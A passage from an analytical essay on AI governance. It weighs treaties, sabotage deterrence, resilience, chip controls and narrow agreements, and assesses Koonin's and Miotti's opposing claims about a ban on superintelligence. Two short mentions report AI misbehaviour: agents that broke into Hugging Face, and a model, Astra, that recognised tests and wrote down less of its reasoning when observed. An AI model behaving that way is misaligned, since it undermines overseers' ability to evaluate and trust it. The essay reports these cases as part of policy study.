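which means when $s$ is above about 11 percent. Now suppose the rival has a 60 percent chance of noticing the project in time, a 40 percent chance of daring to attack it, and a 50 percent chance of succeeding. Multiplied together, these come to 12 percent, so even an unreliable threat is just enough.

It isn't enough against a country that expects restraint to leave it permanently behind. If joint restraint is worth only 40 to that country, $s$ has to be above 56 percent. Sabotage is therefore least effective against a country that is behind and has a lot to gain, and many Americans see China that way.

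The chance that a government would dare to attack may also be lower than 40 percent. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. They think a government might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. If they are right, the threat of attack is least credible early on, when a small act of sabotage might be enough, and becomes more credible as carrying it out becomes more dangerous.

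In his chapter in the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller suggests that a state could avoid being attacked by protecting and hiding its AI facilities, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals. Any sensible government would try to protect and hide its facilities. But deterrence by sabotage works only while projects stay exposed, so each government's efforts to protect itself would weaken that deterrence. Mueller also notes that a victim may not be able to tell who was behind a covert attack. It could even retaliate against the wrong country.

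The scheme requires a good deal of cooperation, even without a signed agreement. Rivals need a shared understanding of which projects would provoke an attack. They have to leave those projects vulnerable and not treat a limited attack on a data centre as the start of a war. Governments that could reach such an understanding might also be able to agree on a written limit.

### Preparing for harm that nobody prevents

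Koonin would prepare for dangerous AI instead of trying to stop its development everywhere, since he thinks global control is futile. He acknowledges that American rules can't control what other countries build. Under his proposal, developers in the United States would keep detailed records of what their models can do, how they tested them and what went wrong, and a government body could read the records in confidence. He borrows the idea from bank supervision, where examiners stay in continuous contact with a bank and can demand changes before a problem becomes a crisis. He warns that poorly designed reporting rules could turn into "compliance theater".

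He also wants the government to protect critical infrastructure, learn to detect and counter hostile AI systems, and guard model weights against theft. He would have it fund interpretability research, which aims to explain what a model has learned and predict how it will behave in new situations. Companies invest too little in it because everyone benefits from the results. The rest of his agenda is to make narrow international agreements and keep the United States at the frontier.

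Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion about resilience through a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think attempts to keep AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen the defenses an attacker has to get past to cause harm. For example, an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

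Strengthening defenses is the best approach to misuse by small groups, since it still works when attackers have an open-weight model. In the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that such groups are the main danger, because advanced AI could help them build biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The defenses still need a lot of work. For example, software companies need to deliver updates faster, now that GLM-5.3 can exploit the delay. For biology, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding by a private initiative to screen DNA orders that 94 percent of countries have no national oversight of research that could be misused. Koonin notes that leading AI executives have signed a letter calling for stricter rules on DNA, but that the letter doesn't say whether those rules should cover AI companies.

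A country can do most of this without anyone's consent. Disease is an exception, because an attacker could buy DNA in a country that doesn't screen orders and start an epidemic that crosses borders.

Resilience offers much less protection against loss of control. Better network security might have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But Rendall and colleagues compare controlling a determined superintelligence to small children controlling an adult, and better software maintenance would not change that. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach therefore depends heavily on their forecast. Resilience may be sufficient if AI develops slowly enough for institutions to adapt, but probably not if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly.

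A country's own precautions to protect its nuclear forces can do more to calm an arms race than people usually recognise. Fearon argues that even a country with very advanced AI couldn't reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block a retaliatory strike, because the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep key systems off computer networks. A country that took such precautions would have less to fear from falling behind. But its leaders would have to believe this, and Mueller points out that beliefs about AI may affect stability as much as the facts do.

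Koonin's aim of keeping the United States ahead works against this. He argues that if capable AI is coming anyway, it is better for democracies to lead. That preference is reasonable, but trying to stay ahead gives China a reason to catch up, and nothing else in his agenda would slow either country down.

### Agreements on single uses

Even people who reject a general treaty often support narrow agreements. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers global control of AI unwise and unlikely to work because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance. He still thinks treaties and sanctions can help address some malicious uses. For most risks, he would rely on regular contact among governments, developers and professional bodies, and on informal rules, or soft law.

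Koonin would also consider limits on autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control. The measures so far are Xi and Biden's 2024 statement on nuclear launch, the unwritten understanding on military AI from Shenzhen, and a planned channel for reporting incidents, none of which restricts what a company may develop.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, suggests what to expect from such agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues give several reasons why the superpowers could accept it: violations would have been easy to see, the treaty left research alone, and few people at the time thought the weapons would be useful. A ban on deploying something is also easier to recover from than a ban on developing it, because a country that has kept its research program can respond quickly if a rival cheats. These features make narrow agreements acceptable to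 rivals, but they also keep the agreements from slowing the development of frontier AI.

They can still reduce the danger of an arms race. A hotline could stop two governments from mistaking an accident for an attack, and a ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches would remove one way for a crisis to escalate. For misuse by small groups, which no treaty would bind directly, the most useful agreement would probably be one that required every country to pass laws making DNA suppliers screen their orders.

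### The six measures against the three goals

| Measure | Preventing loss of control | Limiting misuse by small groups | Preventing an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | Partly. It can bind the leading companies, but not foreign or military projects | Partly. It can require safeguards, but not on foreign open-weight models | No. It usually exempts military AI |
| Voluntary commitments | Weakly. One company can pause while others continue | Weakly. Careful companies restrict access, but others may publish | No. Governments make no promises |
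| Coalition with chip controls | Partly, if it spends its lead on safety | Weakly. It delays new models but can't recall old ones | No. It may make a race worse |
| Threatened sabotage | Partly, if the threat is credible | No. Small groups have no large project to attack | Unclear. It could deter a race or start a war |
| Resilience | Weakly. It may contain today's agents, but not a superintelligence | Largely. It works whichever model attackers use | Partly. Secure nuclear forces make a rival's lead less alarming |
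| Agreements on single uses | Weakly. They leave development alone | Partly, through DNA screening | Partly, through hotlines and limits on nuclear uses |

The ratings assume that governments pursue each measure seriously, which in several cases they haven't. On that assumption, the claim that only a treaty will work is weakest for misuse, because the models already in circulation make resilience necessary even with a treaty.

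How well a national law can substitute for international regulation in preventing loss of control depends largely on how far governments want to reduce the risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone loses control of a frontier system in the next decade, with 7 percentage points coming from American developers and 3 from Chinese ones. These figures are invented, and adding them is a fair approximation when they are this small. An American law that removed half of the American risk would reduce the total to 6.5 percent. To halve the total, the law would have to remove 5 of the 7 American points, or about 71 percent, which is ambitious but conceivable. No American law could bring the total below 3 percent unless it also changed what Chinese companies did.

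The 3 points would grow if Chinese developers saw a chance to take the lead and hurried. They might shrink if those developers depend on copying American advances, because there would be less to copy. Someone who wants to make the risk negligible therefore has a good argument that national measures won't be enough, but someone who would be content to halve it does not.

Slowing the arms race is the hardest goal to reach without an agreement, because at least two governments have to hold back. Secure nuclear forces and better intelligence can make them less afraid of each other, but neither slows the competition.

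### Substitutes, complements and steps towards a treaty

| Measure | Whose consent it needs | Relation to a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| National law | No other state's | Complement, and a likely first step |
| Voluntary commitments | No state's, but rivals must follow to make them last | Weak complement, and a step if they become law |
| Coalition with chip controls | The main suppliers' governments | Substitute, which could help or hinder a treaty |
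| Threatened sabotage | The rival's tacit acceptance | Substitute, or a way to enforce a treaty |
| Resilience | Mostly nobody's | Substitute for misuse, complement for the other goals |
| Agreements on single uses | Every state that takes part | Step towards a wider treaty |

National law is a step toward a treaty, which would depend on it. A hotline needs domestic reporting rules, and a cap needs governments with the power to impose it on their own companies. The White House Accord is weak, but the auditors that companies hire under it could give the government some of the necessary experience.

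Small agreements have grown into large ones before. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began with the G7 countries and now has 40 members. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a few leading countries could likewise align their own AI standards first and bring in others later. But in both examples the founding members already wanted roughly the same thing. A group of democracies that agreed on AI standards might attract Brazil or India without making China any more willing to join.

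A coalition that tries to stay ahead could make a treaty harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect verified limits to be easiest before any country pulls far ahead, because a government that is unsure of winning a race has more reason to accept limits on everyone than one that is confident. President Harry Truman, for example, insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, although Robert Oppenheimer had explained why it soon would. Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards depends on leaders giving up an advantage when it looks most secure.

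Tracking advanced chips would be worthwhile whichever approach governments choose. To enforce its export controls, the coalition needs to know where the chips are, and inspectors would need the same information to verify a cap. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend starting now, with tracking hardware in individual chips and a requirement that sellers know who their customers are. The United States could impose both on its own companies without waiting for China.

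## Two claims judged from start to finish

A government can start tracking chips without deciding whether a treaty is possible, but it needs a view on that before it spends years negotiating one. Koonin and Miotti gave opposite answers in 2026. Koonin wrote in June that problems of verification and self-interest make a comprehensive treaty on AI development "futile". Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME in September, said governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". In an article for the British broadcaster LBC that month, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti called a worldwide prohibition "the only way to prevent this threat".

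### What the two authors claim

Koonin and Miotti both qualify their claims. Koonin supports narrow agreements and accepts that his argument may weaken if research into how models work makes "future oversight more tractable than current oversight". Miotti wants "a coalition of strong countries" to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it, starting with bilateral agreements. He calls the ban "an ambitious goal", would leave most AI alone and doesn't want a global regulator. So he doesn't claim that only a treaty signed by every state would work.

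| | Koonin | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Governments, above all the American one | The United States, Britain and their allies |
| Goal | Constraining the development of capable AI worldwide | Preventing human extinction by superintelligence |
| Deadline | None | None |
| What he rules out | A comprehensive treaty | Merely slowing development |
| What he favors | Transparency rules, resilience, American leadership and narrow agreements | A worldwide prohibition on superintelligence |

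The missing deadlines matter because "futile before 2030" is much easier to defend than "futile for ever". Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, does give a rough date when it asks for money. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about $50 million a year would give them "a concrete chance" of an international prohibition in the next few years.

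Koonin holds different policies to different standards. He judges comprehensive control by whether it prevents "capable AI from being developed by actors outside the framework", a standard no arms treaty has ever met. Yet he says that the Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear inspections, which Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded for a time, are "not nothing". A cap that held back the largest training runs for ten years would also be "not nothing". His evidence supports the claim that a treaty can't stop everyone much better than it supports the claim that a treaty can't achieve anything worth having.

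### Which of Koonin's obstacles are permanent

Nobody can find every copy of a model that its developer has published. This is the only part of Koonin's argument that comes close to a barrier no choice can remove, though he calls all three of his problems "hard constraints".

Checking what the chips in a declared data centre are computing is a "not yet" problem, because engineers have designed tools for it but haven't finished them. Koonin's other two obstacles are things that people will not do. Governments won't keep burdensome promises, and doctors, farmers and programmers won't stop pressing for better AI. Hahn's commentary, *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, sounds just as final as Koonin's paper, but its argument also rests partly on unwillingness, which could change. Hahn considers a pause structurally unlikely, partly because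 states are "currently far less willing to accept the costs" of serious verification than they were for nuclear weapons.

Miotti gives some evidence that attitudes are changing. On 8 September, Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Days later, after a departing Anthropic engineer warned about extinction, more than 70 parliamentarians asked the prime minister to adopt the bill. US Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But Britain can't bind the United States or China, and Trump restated his opposition to global rules two months later.

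### Can outsiders see frontier training?

The verification premise matters most, because reliably detecting breaches would also reduce the self-interest problem. If nobody could detect a breach, even governments that wanted a treaty would have little reason to trust it.

The New Indian Express agrees with Koonin that training looks like ordinary computing from the outside. It compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Hahn points out that Anthropic, which has called for a way to pause, concedes that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

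The test ban also suggests a way forward, since the negotiators got their treaty by basing it on what each side could observe. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a similar approach for AI. Two of them, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run finished models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. These chips could also block any model that hadn't passed certain tests. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones arrived.

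Under this "hardwired pause", inspectors would watch chip factories and wouldn't need to know what each new chip was computing. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers argue that the factories would be hard to hide or replace. They need ASML lithography machines, each of which takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship and uses mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. To go well beyond Astra, OpenAI's leading model, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were serving customers.

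The three researchers warn that governments would need a thorough census of existing chips, and that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists. The census looks like the weakest point, given how many chips smugglers may already have taken into China. No government has tried the scheme, so it doesn't refute Koonin's premise, but it undermines his claim that there is "no facility to inspect at the international level". The scheme might also help with copied models, since new chips could be designed not to run them, though ordinary computers would still run the smaller ones.

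### Four steps and a range

A treaty works only if governments agree on it, detect breaches, enforce the terms and keep it going. The table shows how much the treaty's overall chance of working depends on the chance of each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Assumption | Agreement | Detection | Enforcement | Endurance | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
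| Good odds throughout | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 41% |
| Each success helps the next | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 17% |
| Low estimate for a cap on the largest runs | 30% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| High estimate for a cap on the largest runs | 70% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 27% |

Raising the probability of each step from 50 to 80 percent makes the treaty more than six times as likely to work. The third row accounts for how one success can lead to another. Good inspections give governments evidence to act on, for example, and a treaty that has already survived a violation may be more likely to last.

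The last two rows are judgments about a ten-year cap on the largest training runs, assuming that Washington and Beijing both seriously try. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limit missiles, but most rivals never reach such a deal. Inspectors could probably find very large sites but might miss a cluster of 1,000 chips. No stronger country could punish Washington or Beijing for cheating. Rivals have kept arms treaties for more than a decade, but members of this one would have to keep tightening the cap as training got cheaper.

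With a 2 to 27 percent chance of success, such a treaty would probably fail, but "futile" is too strong. Changing the goal matters more than changing any of these estimates. If the treaty had to stop everyone everywhere from developing capable AI, the chance of detecting every breach might be 1 percent. Even with the high estimates for the other steps, the overall chance of success would then be about 0.3 percent.

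Effort helps most at the weakest step. Raising a step from 30 to 40 percent increases the total by a third, while raising one from 80 to 90 percent increases it by an eighth.

### The options Miotti leaves out

Miotti's LBC article rejects only one alternative by name, slowing down, which he says "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He has a good case against leaving the pace to companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

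But governments could also slow development together. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Kokotajlo argues that any delay gives society more time to solve the problems superintelligence would bring. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on the threat of sabotage. Miotti partly adopts this approach when he asks for "credible deterrence".

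Amadori, a ControlAI colleague, tries to rule out the other plans in *The Three Filters*, a statement of his personal views. He argues that almost every plan for surviving superintelligence leads to war, extinction or permanent dictatorship. This is a reasonable way to compare plans if the ban has to pass the same test. A coalition that threatened China to stop it from building superintelligence could also start a war.

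No single barrier blocks company promises, national laws and safety research alike, so Miotti would have to rule out each one separately, and then their combinations.

### How much depends on the definition

Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and "which no human can control". Under this definition, safety research can't make superintelligence safe, because a system that people could control wouldn't count as superintelligence. The definition therefore hides the most important premise, which is that developers who build AI this powerful will be unable to control it, however long they take.

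RUSI's commentary relies on the same premise when it argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That is true, but a government that trusted its own engineers would think they could control what they built.

Recent tests give some support to the premise. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers couldn't say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. These results show that developers' current methods for checking AI are failing, but not that better methods are impossible.

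Persuasion rejects the whole scenario as a "trope of science fiction" and argues that advanced AI is much more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for instance by helping to design a universal vaccine. But these possible benefits don't show that developers could control the system that provided them. Even people who fear extinction are often less certain of it than Miotti. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* cites the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. If he is roughly right, humanity will probably survive, though his estimate may already allow for some regulation.

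Suppose there are three ways to avoid extinction without a worldwide ban. Progress could stall before superintelligence, researchers could learn to control it in time, or national laws and deterrence could together keep anyone from building it. A pessimist might give these chances of 5, 10 and 5 percent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 19 percent, and it can't be below 10 percent even if they aren't. An optimist might say 40, 50 and 25 percent, which gives 78 percent if they are independent. These inputs are guesses, but even the pessimist's aren't low enough to justify calling a ban "the only way".

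### A temporary ban is also a delay

If delaying superintelligence does nothing to reduce the threat, a ban that collapses after ten years does nothing either. Miotti could answer that his ban would be permanent. But even if it had a 70 percent chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting fifty years would be $0.7^5$, or about 17 percent. In the high estimate above, that would cut the overall chance of success from 27 percent to less than 7 percent. A ban might become easier to keep as people got used to it, but cheaper training would make it harder.

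He could say instead that ten years would be valuable because researchers might solve the control problem in that time. That is a much better argument for a ban, but it means slowing down has some value too. The choice then depends on how much time each policy would gain and what its downsides would be.

### When an unlikely policy is worth trying

A low chance of success doesn't settle whether to try. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $B$ the benefit of success compared with the next-best policy. Let $C$ be the cost of trying, $L$ the extra loss if the attempt fails, and $O$ the value of other options that it closes off. Trying is worthwhile when

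$$pB > C + (1-p)L + O,$$

which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C + L + O}{B + L}.$$

The table applies this rule to two ways of seeking a treaty, with invented values and a benefit of 100 in both cases.

| Attempt | Cost of trying | Extra loss if it fails | Options closed off | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening talks while development continues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2% |
| Pausing alone and hoping the rival follows | 5 | 20 | 5 | 25% |

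The range of 2 to 27 percent applies only if both governments try. If Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing will try seriously, the range falls to about 0.7 to 11 percent. Opening talks is worthwhile across most of that range, but pausing alone isn't worthwhile anywhere in it. Washington would learn early in the talks whether Beijing was serious, and could stop before it had given up much.

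Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among people who were worried about AI, gives two reasons why a failed pause could do harm. China could catch up if only the United States stopped. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so when it ended, companies could use them to make one sudden leap instead of many small advances that researchers could study. A hardwired pause would largely avoid this second problem, known as compute overhang, because factories would stop making chips for training.

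How much harm a failure does also depends on when it happens. Talks that collapse do little harm, but a treaty that governments ratify and then can't enforce may do much more. Koonin fears this later failure when he warns of "the illusion of safety without substance".

The benefit, $B$, depends on what people do with the time a pause gives them. Hahn asks what a pause is meant to lead to, and complains that Anthropic's June report doesn't say what researchers must achieve before development resumes. If nobody can answer his question, $B$ is smaller than it first appears.

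If $B$ is the survival of humanity, almost any policy can pass this test. Safety research and resilience would pass too, because they might also save humanity. A government with limited time and money still has to ask which policy reduces the risk most.

### Seven common mistakes

| Mistake | How to spot it |
|---|---|
| Using a double standard | The rejected policy has to work perfectly, while the favored one only has to help. |
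| Calling a refusal an impossibility | The obstacle would disappear if a particular leader changed their mind. |
| Leaving out the deadline | The author says "never", but the evidence is about tools that engineers are still building. |
| Listing too few options | The author rejects one or two alternatives and ignores combinations. |
| Winning by definition | The conclusion follows from the meaning of a key word, whatever the evidence. |
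| Multiplying separate guesses | Each new step lowers the total, and no success makes a later step more likely. |
| Rejecting a policy because it is unlikely to work | The author never says what trying would cost or how likely the alternatives are to work. |

### The two verdicts

Koonin is right that no treaty could keep capable AI from everyone, and about models that people have already copied. He hasn't shown that limiting the largest training runs for several years would be futile. He would be right about such a limit too if someone trained a frontier model on about 1,000 chips, or if inspectors in a realistic trial kept missing large hidden runs. If Chinese and American experts built a monitoring system together and neither team could fool it, his verification argument against the limit would lose most of its force.

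Miotti hasn't shown that a worldwide prohibition is the only way to reduce the risk of extinction. His case is much stronger if the goal is to bring that risk close to zero and nobody can learn to control a superintelligence, because then nobody anywhere can be allowed to build one. Evidence that every known control method works less well as models become more capable would strengthen his claim considerably. The claim would be wrong even for that stricter goal if researchers showed that they could reliably control systems much more capable than themselves.
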